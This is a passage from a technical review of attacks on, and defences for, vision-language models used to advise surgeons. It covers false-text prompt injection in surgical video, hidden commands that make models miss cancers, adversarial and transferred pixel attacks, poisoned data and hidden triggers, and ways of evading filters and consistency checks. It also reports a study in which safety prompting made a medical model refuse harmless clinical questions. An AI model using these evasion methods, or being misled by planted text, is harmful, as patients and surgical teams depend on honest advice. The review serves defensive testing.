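| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 77 | 90 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 57 | 73 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100 | 42 | 70 | 3 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80 | 50 | 97 | 50 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen found all the bleeding in unaltered clips, but they also reported bleeding in more than a quarter of the clips that had none, an error the main test couldn't reveal. The two false messages pushed answers in opposite directions, so their meaning must matter, not only that they cover part of the picture.

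An attacker may only want the surgical team to switch off a monitoring system, and a false "bleeding" message could achieve that. At 120 checks an hour, the message would increase Gemini 2.5 Pro's false alarms from 12 an hour to 40, and Qwen would raise the alarm at 116 of the 120 checks. A team would soon switch off either system.

Less conspicuous text also misled some models. When the researchers disguised the false "no bleeding" message as an equipment reading, GPT-o4-mini-high got 50% right, the same as with the obvious message, and Qwen got 58%. The two Gemini models stayed at 90% or above. With very small text, all four models scored between 73% and 88%.

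Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgeon watching the monitor is not a sufficient safeguard, because the surgeon could miss false text among familiar readings. This is plausible, but they didn't show the clips to surgeons to see how many would notice it. The conclusion is better supported when the attacker changes only the model's copy of the video, because then even large text doesn't appear on the monitor.

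With ten clips per group, the percentages are imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 77% is 23 correct answers out of 30, on ten clips. If the result had been eight out of ten independent clips, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%. The experiment shows that false text can make models miss bleeding and raise false alarms, but it is too small to rank the models reliably or provide an error rate for a safety case.

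### Perception or rationalisation

In the last bleeding experiment, the models had to write out their reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), describing the colour, flow, source and amount of any fluid before giving a verdict. False text led to errors in these descriptions as well as in the verdict. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%, and Qwen's from 97% to 57%. Descriptions of colour were less affected. Zhang and colleagues infer that the text corrupts the model's perception of the scene instead of merely overriding its final decision.

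The experiment doesn't establish this. A model generates its written steps piece by piece, as it does the verdict, and they don't record its internal computation. If the false text had already made "no bleeding" the most likely verdict, the model could produce steps that fit it. The scoring can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers marked a step as correct whenever it was characteristic of bleeding. The pattern of errors also fits both. Red tissue is compatible with "no bleeding" but flowing blood is not, so a model that fitted its steps to the message would misreport flow and amount but could still report colour correctly.

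Measurements from inside the model provide better evidence. Paul and colleagues measured how false text in skin photographs changed the lists of numbers that three vision encoders produced from them. The numbers shifted towards the meaning of the text by 0.27 to 0.37, on a scale where zero means no closer to that meaning than to unrelated phrases. Neutral text matched in size, position and contrast produced a shift of 0.04, and blur and compression produced one of 0.02, neither clearly different from zero. The false text therefore takes effect in these encoders when they convert the picture into numbers.

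That supports part of what Zhang and colleagues infer. However, the three encoders belong to other systems, and an encoder's output may contain both the false claim and the evidence against it. A researcher could check by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output for attacked bleeding clips. If the classifier still found the bleeding, the model must have lost the information at a later stage. Outsiders could run this test on Qwen, whose internals are public, but not on Gemini or GPT models. The result matters for safeguards that compare a model's steps with its verdict, since they raise no alarm when both match the false text.

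Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently protect the models against attack. With it, the share of correct verdicts under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen and from 57% to 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, stayed at 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high. The test used ten clips, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published results from repeating the experiments on 2026 models. Resistance had already improved within the Gemini family. When false text appeared throughout the clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 22% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50%. The newer model's answers also occasionally included a warning that text in the video was inconsistent with the scene.

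The closest test of later models used everyday scenes, like those a wearable camera might record, rather than medical ones. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested how 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL, responded to false text in these scenes. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the false answer without attributing it to the text in the scene. Attacks succeeded most often when the model had to make an explicit judgement or give guidance, which surgical decision support also requires.

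Newer models also differ in how much they rely on images. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better when it received the images with the questions. The Claude models gained modestly from the images, and Gemini 3 Pro interpreted them better than its predecessor. Nobody can predict from these results whether a given model will resist false text better or worse than the 2025 models, so a developer has to repeat the test on the exact version it plans to use.

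### Other kinds of attack

Zhang and colleagues call vulnerability to prompt injection a generalisable measure of a model's robustness. Their experiments can't show this, because they tested only one class of attack. The other classes exploit different weaknesses and require different access:

| Class | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Demonstrated on surgical video? |
|---|---|---|---|
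| Prompt injection | Adds misleading text to the question or picture | Access to the input | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Adversarial perturbation | Makes small calculated changes to the picture | Access to the input, and usually a copy of the model | No known case for a VLM |
| Transferred attack | Calculates the changes on another model | Access to the input, and a similar model | No known case for a VLM |
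| Poisoned training data | Adds false or manipulated examples | Access to the data before training | No known case for a VLM |
| Hidden trigger | Teaches the model to fail when a chosen pattern appears | Access to the data or the model, and later to the input | No known case for a VLM |

#### Hidden commands

The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection narrowly, as input that a model interprets as instructions instead of data. The false status messages in the surgical study contain claims about the patient rather than instructions, so they don't fit that definition well. A model trained to ignore instructions hidden in an image might still rely on a false claim, so a developer should test with both kinds of input.

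Clusmann and colleagues tested whether commands could make four models report that an organ with cancer looked healthy. They made 594 attempts using 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six imaging types, including endoscopy. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer.

| Model | Without an attack | With a hidden command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
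| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Barely noticeable text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Commands placed in the preceding image had a weaker effect. An attack could therefore affect later advice if a surgical system keeps earlier frames or answers in memory.

The attacks succeeded in 32% of attempts on endoscopic images and 61% on microscope slides, but with only three images of each type, this difference may be due to chance. Every image contained a cancer, so the study can't show whether commands would also produce false alarms. Newer models have since replaced the four tested.

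#### Calculated changes to the picture

An adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixels in an image by a tiny amount, without adding any readable message. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to lighten or darken each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. Formally, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε* at any pixel, such that the model answers correctly on the original image *x* but wrongly on *x* + *δ*.

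*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) cites 2019 research in which image changes imperceptible to people made deep-learning software misclassify chest X-rays. That software was task-specific, so this weakness, unlike prompt injection, can also affect models that don't process language. False text may be an easier way to manipulate large VLMs. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that it had advantages over calculated image changes on a large open model and needed little computing power.

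The closest work in surgery does not attack a VLM through its video. *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* (2022) concerns the robustness of task-specific models that recognise surgical actions. *Surgical-VQLA++* (2024) describes a model that answers questions about robotic surgery. During training, its developers added calculated changes to the model's combined internal representation of the image and question rather than to the image itself.

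#### Attacks transferred from another model

An attacker without a copy of the target model can calculate the changes on a similar model and hope they also work on the target. Ghosh and colleagues tried this in April 2026 on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and skin photographs. They calculated the changes on four freely available image encoders, confined them to the background away from the diseased area, and tested the altered images on six VLMs. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal.

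Each attack's score, from 0 to 1, combines how far it moved the diagnosis with how closely the altered picture resembled the original. The attack scored 0.67 on the open model InternVL and 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that keeping a model's internals secret doesn't fully protect it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An AI judge rated the change in diagnosis, so 0.41 does not mean that 41% of diagnoses were wrong. Ghosh and colleagues label GPT-5's ultrasound results "predicted", so they may not be measurements. The researchers also describe the changes to the pictures as imperceptible, but three medical interns gave the altered pictures an average quality rating of 3.5, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means indistinguishable from the original.

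Surgical video may be harder to manipulate. Ghosh and colleagues expect their method to work less well on microscope slides because they have little background to alter, and the same may be true of keyhole surgery, where tissue often fills the whole frame. The changes would also have to survive video compression and still work as the camera moves. These are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to surgery, but they don't show that surgical models are safe.

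#### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Attackers can also tamper with the training data long before the operation. Suppose a developer trains the CVS checker on a shared video collection in which someone has labelled some poor views as good. The checker may then learn to approve poor views in general, which a correctly labelled test set should reveal. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger by adding the same small pattern to each mislabelled clip. The trained model then works normally until the pattern appears in the live video.

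Ordinary accuracy tests can't find such a trigger, because the test clips don't contain the pattern. Developers who build on someone else's model are particularly exposed, because they can't inspect all the data it was trained on. Attackers can also target systems that look up reference cases before they answer. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that plant false material in such a reference collection without changing the model.

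### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Developers can start with VSF-Med, a published set of attacks. It combines ten categories of manipulative text with six kinds of image change to generate more than 30,000 test cases from 5,000 chest X-rays. Two AI judges rate each answer from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical) on eight dimensions, such as leaks of confidential data and impact on medical decisions. The sum of the eight scores, from 0 to 32, determines the risk tier.

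The categories make a useful checklist, but the total score can be misleading. An answer with a 4 for impact on medical decisions and zeros elsewhere has a total of 4, which VSF-Med classifies as low risk. A CVS checker that displayed "visible" for an unmet criterion could get that score. The judges' reliability is also unclear, because Sadanandan and Behzadan report the correlation between the judges' ratings as above 0.82 on every dimension in one place and as 0.22 to 0.76 in another.

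A fixed set of attack texts also favours some models over others. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the texts that worked best on Llama-3.2, and that model was then the most vulnerable of the five they tested. GPT-4o did better, but the texts had not been chosen to work on it. In a fair comparison, testers would put the same time and effort into attacking each model.

The same problem arises whenever a developer adds a safeguard. If the developer installs a filter that detects printed text and then repeats the old tests, the results will improve because the old attacks all use text. In the skin study by Paul and colleagues, a text detector flagged 83% of the attacked pictures, but they note that it worked only because the attack was text. An attacker who knows about the filter can switch to calculated changes that contain no text. Testers must do the same, so they need full knowledge of the safeguards.

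An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Paul and colleagues tested a system that compared each skin photograph with similar reference cases. When the software first cropped the photograph to the lesion, false text raised the share of non-cancers among the five closest matches by 37 percentage points. When it used the whole photograph, the increase was only 10 points, because shrinking the larger picture made the text too small for the encoder to read. A tester who tried only whole photographs could have wrongly concluded that the encoder was robust, and a later software update that changed the picture size could make the attack more effective.

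For the CVS checker, an adaptive test might run as follows:

1. The developer freezes the complete system, including its safeguards, and records the model version.
2. A separate team receives a full description of the safeguards and a fixed allowance of time and queries.
3. The team develops its attacks on practice clips and chooses the most successful ones.
4. The team applies them to new patients' clips, with both met and unmet criteria. Each clip also appears unaltered and with harmless text.
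5. If the developer changes anything in response, the team looks for new attacks as well as repeating the old ones.

The harmless text is a control. Endoscopy equipment already prints readings on the picture, and Paul and colleagues, discussing an earlier study of tissue slides, note that misleading text can get into medical images by accident. If the checker gives wrong answers whenever any text appears, it will fail even without an attacker.

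The results should include the success rate of the most effective attack as well as the average. Suppose the team tries each of ten attacks on 100 unmet criteria. Nine never succeed, and the tenth makes the model wrongly answer "visible" 60 times. The average success rate is 6%, but an attacker who has practised will use the attack that works 60% of the time.

The risk of a successful attack also grows with the number of attempts. If an attack has a 5% chance of hiding a bleed from the model at each check, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 120 checks (1 − 0.95¹²⁰). The CVS checker gives an attacker far fewer chances because it runs only when the surgeon presses the pedal.

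No number of failed attacks can prove that a system is secure. If an attack fails on all 149 unmet criteria in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds in no more than about 2% of similar cases, but that figure does not cover attacks the team didn't think of. Accuracy tests work because the test patients can be a fair sample of future patients, whereas attackers choose their methods and may choose one because nobody has tested it. The test report should therefore state which attacks the team tried, what it knew about the system and how long it spent, so that readers can judge how thorough the testing was.

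## Add safeguards and test them

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough and recommend checks at several points between the endoscope and the screen, but they did not test any of these checks. Most measured results for such checks come from everyday photographs or still medical images, so a developer can use the results to choose safeguards but not to predict how well those safeguards will work in surgery.

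### The video link

Encryption hides the video from an intruder on the hospital network. The link also needs authentication to stop the intruder from altering the video. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each frame, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the frame, the codes don't match and the software rejects it. The code should also cover the frame number and the time. Otherwise an intruder could record a clean dissection and send it again ten minutes later with valid codes. The model's answer and the identity of the clip it refers to need the same protection on the way back.

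Encrypting a video frame takes little time. An uncompressed Full HD frame is about 6.2 megabytes, so a processor that encrypts 2 gigabytes a second needs about 3 milliseconds to encrypt one. Measurements of the delay over secure links to surgical AI appear to be lacking, so the developer has to time the real equipment.

Authentication proves where a frame came from, but not that its content is true. If malware on the endoscopy unit adds "No bleeding detected" before the unit computes the authentication code, the frame still passes the check. Authentication also introduces a new failure, because an expired key blocks genuine video.

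### The question

The critical view of safety (CVS) checker accepts no typed questions, so an attacker has none to alter. This adds no delay but gives up the flexibility that makes a vision-language model (VLM) attractive. The developer should store its standing instructions with the model so a hospital computer doesn't have to send them with every clip.

The software can restrict the output in the same way. If the model returns anything other than "visible", "not confirmed" or "cannot assess" for a criterion, the screen displays "cannot assess". This stops a hidden command from showing the surgeon arbitrary text, but not from making the model answer "visible".

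Better-worded instructions are the easiest defence to add, but the evidence that they work is poor. Clusmann and colleagues instructed their four models to answer ethically and repeated the hidden-command attacks in 54 scenarios per model. The instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but made no significant difference for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Every image contained a cancer, so the test couldn't show whether the instruction also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet report cancers that weren't there.

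Instructions can make a model too cautious. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025) added examples of refused requests to the input of LLaVA-Med-v1, an open medical model. With two examples, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 73% to 18%, but the share of harmless clinical questions it refused rose from 2% to 31%. With 16 examples, it refused 6% of the harmless questions but answered 33% of the harmful requests. The requests concerned misconduct such as insurance fraud, not false text in pictures, so only the trade-off is relevant to surgery.

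### Text in the picture

Software that finds unexpected text can block the clip, cover the text or replace it. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested replacement on everyday images. Their method, QuISE, works in four steps:

1. A text detector and the VLM find the text in the picture.
2. The VLM selects the text that could affect its answer to the question.
3. The software makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text in each with a different word, unrelated to the question or the scene.
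4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, the system uses them. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 8,558 attacked pictures. The warning prompt asks the model to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
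| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused, compared with 19% to 29% for the warning prompt. It changed about 1% of the answers that were right despite the attack into wrong ones, compared with 2% to 13% for the prompt.

The last step of QuISE is wrong for surgery. When the two copies give different answers, or any part of the defence fails, the system returns its answer for the original picture, which may be the attacked one. A surgical system should display "cannot assess" instead. Speed is another obstacle, because the method queries the VLM about six times per picture. At half a second per query, the queries alone would take about three seconds, which exceeds the CVS checker's two-second limit.

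Covering text is quicker, but it has to remove the text's meaning. In a separate test on 600 attacked pictures, Lu and colleagues found that mild blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text raised accuracy only from 57% to 65%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on clean pictures. This matters for filters that blur text, such as the one in *Devil in the Lens*, which uses a language model to score each piece of text for risk and blurs any that scores above 0.7. A false message that imitates an equipment reading might also score too low for the filter to blur it.

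Simple text detection finds attacks better than these results might suggest. In the study by Paul and colleagues, the detector caught 83% of attacked skin photographs and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones. But a surgical clip contains many pictures, and one false flag is enough to flag the whole clip. If each of 30 pictures has a 5% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the detector will flag 79% of clean clips (1 − 0.95³⁰). To keep false flags to 5% of clips, it could wrongly flag only about 0.17% of pictures. Neighbouring pictures look alike, so the real figure would be lower than 79%, but the developer should still set the threshold by measuring false flags on whole clips.

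Legitimate text is the other source of false flags. The equipment adds readings to the picture, so a filter that blocks all text would block nearly every clip. The best remedy is to take the model's copy of the video before the readings are added. Any printed message in that copy is suspicious, although instruments with a maker's name or a scale can still trigger the filter. If the equipment offers no such copy, the software can ignore the places where readings usually appear, but an attacker can then put false text there.

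The detector's input also needs at least as high a resolution as the VLM's. The small red text used by Zhang and colleagues was 1% of the picture's height, or about 11 pixels in Full HD. If the picture is shrunk to 336 pixels high for the detector, the text is about 3 pixels high and practically invisible, but a VLM that processes the full picture may still read it.

### The model itself

No text filter can catch an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation adds no words. The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer calculates an attack against the current model and then trains the model to answer correctly when given the attacked image.

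In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on OmniMedVQA, a collection of questions about still medical images. They used nearly 89,000 image–question pairs covering eight types of image: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, microscopy, skin photographs and two kinds of eye scan. None came from surgical video. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that most harms the answer while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The table gives the accuracy of one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with three kinds of preparation. Both trained versions write out their reasoning.

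| Version | Unaltered images | Images attacked with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the collection | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Trained on unaltered images | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained on attacked images (SafeMed-R1) | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Ordinary training made the model much more accurate but also much easier to attack. The comparison with the untrained version is rough because that version's scores for each image type are all whole percentages, which suggests a smaller test sample. The difference between the two trained versions is clearer. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3 points on unaltered images and raised it by 59 points under attack. Adversarial training adds no delay during surgery, apart from the time the model needs to write out its reasoning.

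However, Pramana and colleagues tested SafeMed-R1 only against the kind of attack used to train it. They did not try text attacks, other methods of calculating pixel changes, or attacks designed around the model's reasoning, so SafeMed-R1 might offer no protection against a text attack such as the words "No bleeding detected".

SafeMed-R1 also describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee, randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, queries the model about each and uses the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the common answer's probability is at least *p*, no change smaller than

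*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The guarantee covers only very small changes to the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.9, then *R* is 0.32. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, and changing each by one step out of 255 already amounts to a change of about 2.3. Adding a printed caption changes the picture even more. The method is also slow, because processing 100 noisy copies at half a second each would take 50 seconds on one computer. Pramana and colleagues call its use on realistic medical workloads an open problem.

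*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence, works on the model's internal values. It first measures how those values normally behave on clean pictures. For each new picture, it identifies the patterns that deviate most from normal and checks whether the answer becomes much less likely without them. It also checks whether the same answer stays likely after an unrelated question such as "What is the capital of France?" If either test suggests an attack, the model answers again with the unusual patterns removed.

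In tests on everyday images with four open models, AVERT reduced the success rate of pixel attacks from 86–90% to at most 0.6%. It flagged about 5% of clean answers, and the models kept at least 96% of their usual scores. The attacker in these tests had a copy of the model but didn't know about the defence. When Nguyen and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of it, 26% succeeded in one setting and 23% in another, compared with 84% and 75% for the same images without AVERT. This second test was small, with 12 images in the first setting and 48 questions in the second.

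AVERT needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital can't add it to a commercial VLM it reaches through a cloud service. Most of the attacks in the study forced strange output, such as advertisements, random characters or commands to send email. An attack on the CVS checker would force a normal answer, "visible", and nobody appears to have tested AVERT on answers like that.

### Findings that contradict the verdict

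Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the model's intermediate findings with its verdict. If the findings include flowing red fluid but the verdict is "no bleeding", the software could raise an alert.

The published percentages give a rough idea of how well a check for contradictions would work. Under attack, Qwen 2.5-VL described the source of the fluid in a way characteristic of bleeding in 87% of answers, but reached the right verdict in only 67%. So in at least 20% of answers, it described a bleeding source and still missed the bleeding. A check for that contradiction would have caught at least 60% of its wrong verdicts. A check based on flow might have caught none, because Qwen was right about flow in only 57% of answers, compared with 67% for the verdict.

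This estimate comes from ten clips, all with bleeding. The researchers didn't test step-by-step prompting on clips without bleeding, so the check's false-alert rate is unknown. The check also can't catch reasoning that is consistent but wrong. An attacker might therefore evade it with a more complete lie, such as "Irrigation fluid present, no bleeding source", that makes the findings match the wrong verdict. Writing the findings also takes time, up to several seconds for a long explanation.

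### A second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each wrongly report 10% of incomplete views as complete, and the software displays "visible" only when both agree. The rate of false reassurance falls to 1% if their errors are independent, but stays at 10% if they fail on the same views. Requiring agreement also means the software confirms fewer complete views. If each model independently confirms 90% of them, the pair confirms only 81%.

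Clusmann and colleagues used a second copy of the same model as a supervisor. They gave it the same image and the first copy's answer, and told it to look for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for three of the four models, which is unsurprising because the image still contained whatever had misled the first copy.

Two different methods can also share a weakness. The skin-cancer system tested by Paul and colleagues produced one answer by finding similar reference photographs and another from a VLM, which also received those photographs. The researchers then put false text on the lesion. When the software cropped the photograph before the search, both answers were wrong in 55% of all cases, or 71% of the cases with any error. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so comparing them raises no alarm. The largest share of faulty cases that a comparison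 can catch is

cases with one wrong answer / cases with at least one wrong answer,

which was 29% here. When the software searched with the whole photograph, which made the false text harder to read, the figure rose to 57%.

Paul and colleagues then tested a complete safeguard. It flagged disagreements and suspicious image statistics, queried the model again without the reference photographs, and withheld unstable answers. With whole photographs, stable wrong answers fell from 38% to 16%, and the system still answered 82% of cases. With cropped photographs, these errors fell only from 44% to 40%.

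It is better to pair the CVS checker with a task-specific model than with another VLM, because a task-specific model doesn't normally interpret a caption as information about the patient. If the two models run in parallel, the delay is that of the slower one. Both could still fail in heavy smoke or on unusual duct anatomy. Evidence from outside the video is more independent, and some tasks already have it. For example, tampering with the video doesn't change a nurse's sponge count.

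### When to abstain

A model that abstains needs a score that reflects how likely it is to be wrong. Calibration is how well these scores match results. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. A common measure of miscalibration is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers.

In the skin study, the models' stated confidence was unreliable under attack. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points on clean photographs but 61 points with false text and cropping, because the models still reported an average confidence of 86% while most of their answers were wrong. Running the model several times didn't solve the problem either. In 44% of cases, at least four of five runs gave the same wrong answer, up from 5% without an attack.

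#### A worked example

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision rule with a stated error rate, provided new cases resemble old ones. Suppose the CVS checker scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the developer will tolerate a false "visible" in 10% of unmet cases. The developer collects 19 clips in which experts judged a given criterion unmet and sorts the checker's scores for them. The highest three are 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91.

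With *n* clips and an error limit *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.74. The software displays "visible" only for scores above 0.74.

The rule works because a new unmet case is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

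The developer can set a lower threshold in the same way, using 19 clips in which the criterion was met. If their second-lowest score is 0.40, the software displays "not confirmed" below 0.40 and "cannot assess" from 0.40 to 0.74. Comparing two numbers adds practically no delay.

For a 2% limit, the developer needs at least 49 unmet cases by the same formula. But this guarantees 2% only on average over all the sets of 49 cases the developer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. To be 90% confident that the threshold meets the limit, the developer needs at least 114 unmet cases, according to a formula from Xiang and colleagues. For 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 149, the same number as in an error-free accuracy test.

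The three criteria also need a joint limit. If each has a 2% chance of a false "visible", the chance of at least one such error could reach 6% when all three are unmet. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) had the same problem when predicting instrument movements in neurosurgical video. Its separately calculated ranges did not reach the promised joint rate until the researchers corrected for combining them. The simplest correction is to divide the 2% by three, which raises the minimum from 49 to 149 unmet cases per criterion.

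#### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the new case could have been one of the calibration cases. An attacker violates this assumption by searching for a picture that scores 0.95 although the criterion is unmet. That picture's place in the ranking isn't random, so the 10% figure no longer applies.

A new hospital can violate the assumption by accident. If its camera makes fat look paler and raises all scores by 0.1, unmet cases that would score 0.65 elsewhere now pass the threshold. The developer can recalibrate with local clips, but only once they include enough unmet cases. Similar shifts occur even within one carefully organised collection. In the videos used by Xiang and colleagues, experts judged the view adequate in 29% of the development set and 21% of the test set. Their stricter rule still protected patients on the development data when they left a camera maker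 or a country out of the calibration.

The guarantee also covers only the length of monitoring used to set the threshold. Xiang and colleagues took the highest score in 90 seconds of video, after ignoring spikes shorter than three seconds. A system that monitors for ten minutes has more chances to exceed the same threshold, so it needs a new calibration.

Even with a valid limit on how often the system confirms inadequate views, more of its confirmations can be wrong than a surgeon expects. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, about half of all confirmations were of inadequate views. This can happen when inadequate views are common and the system rarely confirms adequate ones. At the stricter threshold, the system confirmed only one adequate view in ten on time, and a surgeon who gets "not confirmed" nearly every time will soon stop pressing the pedal. The developer should therefore set a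 minimum share of useful answers along with the error limit.

Both surgical studies used task-specific models. A VLM can also supply a score, such as the probability it assigns to "visible", but only if the provider gives access to that number.

### Return to the plain video

When a safeguard finds a problem, the system has to stop giving advice without disturbing the surgeon's view. The monitor's cable should bypass the AI computer, and a separate device should overlay the advice on the video. If that device loses power, the plain video should still pass through.

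The display also has to detect when the AI stops working. A simple way to do this is with a watchdog, an independent timer that the AI computer signals every second. If the signal doesn't arrive, the watchdog removes all advice and displays "AI off". The watchdog should also enforce the ten-second limit on each result, because if the AI computer did this itself and crashed just after displaying "visible", the word would stay on the screen.

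A visible "AI off" indicator matters most for continuous monitoring. A bleeding detector is silent both when there is no bleeding and when it has crashed, so without the indicator the team can't tell which has happened. A failure of the CVS checker is easier to notice because the surgeon presses the pedal and gets no result.

With the fallback in place, an attacker can easily switch the system off by printing any text on the video, because the filter will block it. A shutdown is usually better than a false "visible", as long as the team can work safely without the advice. After a suspected attack, the system should stay off until someone has checked it. If it restarted by itself, an intruder could keep trying until an attack got through.

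### How to test each safeguard

Tests must measure the harm a safeguard does as well as the attacks it stops. In the AVERT study, an older defence that redraws each picture to remove hidden changes reduced attack success to zero, but three of the four models kept only about two-thirds of their usual scores. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) offers a useful design. It repeats all 20 of its attacks with each of three defences (a warning prompt, a second check and text masking) and reports both how often the attack succeeds and how often the model still plans the robot's task correctly.

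For a surgical system, the tester should run the same clips with the safeguard on and off, and record the share of attacks the safeguard catches, the share of normal clips that trigger it, the delay it adds, and what happens when it fails. As in the adaptive test of the CVS checker, the attackers should know how the safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Catch rate | False triggers | Added delay | Make the safeguard fail |
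|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure link | Alter, reorder and replay frames; change answers on their way back | Run whole operations on a busy network | Camera to model, with the protection on and off | Let a key expire; the screen should display "AI off" |
| Text check | Vary wording, size, colour, position and duration | Use clips with equipment readings and labelled instruments | Time for all pictures in a clip | Stop the text detector; the clip must not pass unchecked |
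| Fixed question and answers | Try to change the instructions; return answers outside the list | Count valid answers that the software rejects | Time to check the format | Delete the instructions; the model should not run |
| Hardened model | Use pixel attacks of kinds absent from its training | Compare accuracy on clean clips with the ordinary version | Compare answer times | Load the wrong model version; the system should refuse to start |
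| Findings against verdict | Use false text that addresses the findings as well as the verdict | Include bleeding-free clips with red tissue and old blood | Time to write the findings | Remove one finding; the screen should display "cannot assess" |
| Second model | Count attacks that mislead both models | Count correct answers lost through disagreement | Time until the slower model finishes | Stop one model; the other must not answer alone |
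| Abstention | Count wrong answers withheld, separately for attacks and new hospitals | Count correct answers withheld | Time to compute the score, including repeated runs | Remove the score; the screen should display "cannot assess" |
| Return to plain video | Crash, freeze and disconnect the AI at different moments | Count needless shutdowns per 100 operations | Time until old advice disappears | Cut power to the display device; the video should continue |

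The developer must also test the safeguards together, because their false triggers add up. Five checks that each stop 5% of normal clips would together stop about 23% if they triggered independently. Delays add up too, unless the checks run at the same time. If the slowest check sometimes exceeds the two-second limit, the software should display "cannot assess" at two seconds and discard the late answer. It should never display the model's answer first and withdraw it if a check then fails, because the surgeon may already have acted on it.

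## Test the system with surgeons and patients

If every safeguard misses an error, only the surgeon can still catch it. In experiments, doctors accept some of the wrong advice AI gives them, and the share they accept varies widely from task to task. A developer therefore has to measure how surgeons respond to its own product, first on recorded cases and then in the operating room.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

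Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence. A surgeon might cut because the critical view of safety (CVS) checker wrongly displays "visible", or overlook bleeding because a detector gives no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error in fields such as aviation, and notes that the bias appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and accountability.

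Some of the most useful numbers come from endoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, with and without a task-specific AI model. The table compares each of 1,034 judgements made with AI to the same endoscopist's judgement without it.

| AI's advice | Right without AI, right with it | Right without AI, wrong with it | Wrong without AI, right with it | Wrong both times |
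|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 629 | 11 | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists abandoned 20 of 70 right answers (29%) after the AI gave wrong advice, and corrected only 86 of 240 wrong answers (36%) after it gave correct advice. They therefore trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. When asked why they had ignored its advice, they often said only that it "did not feel right". The 29% is a rough estimate because many of the 70 answers may concern the same few videos.

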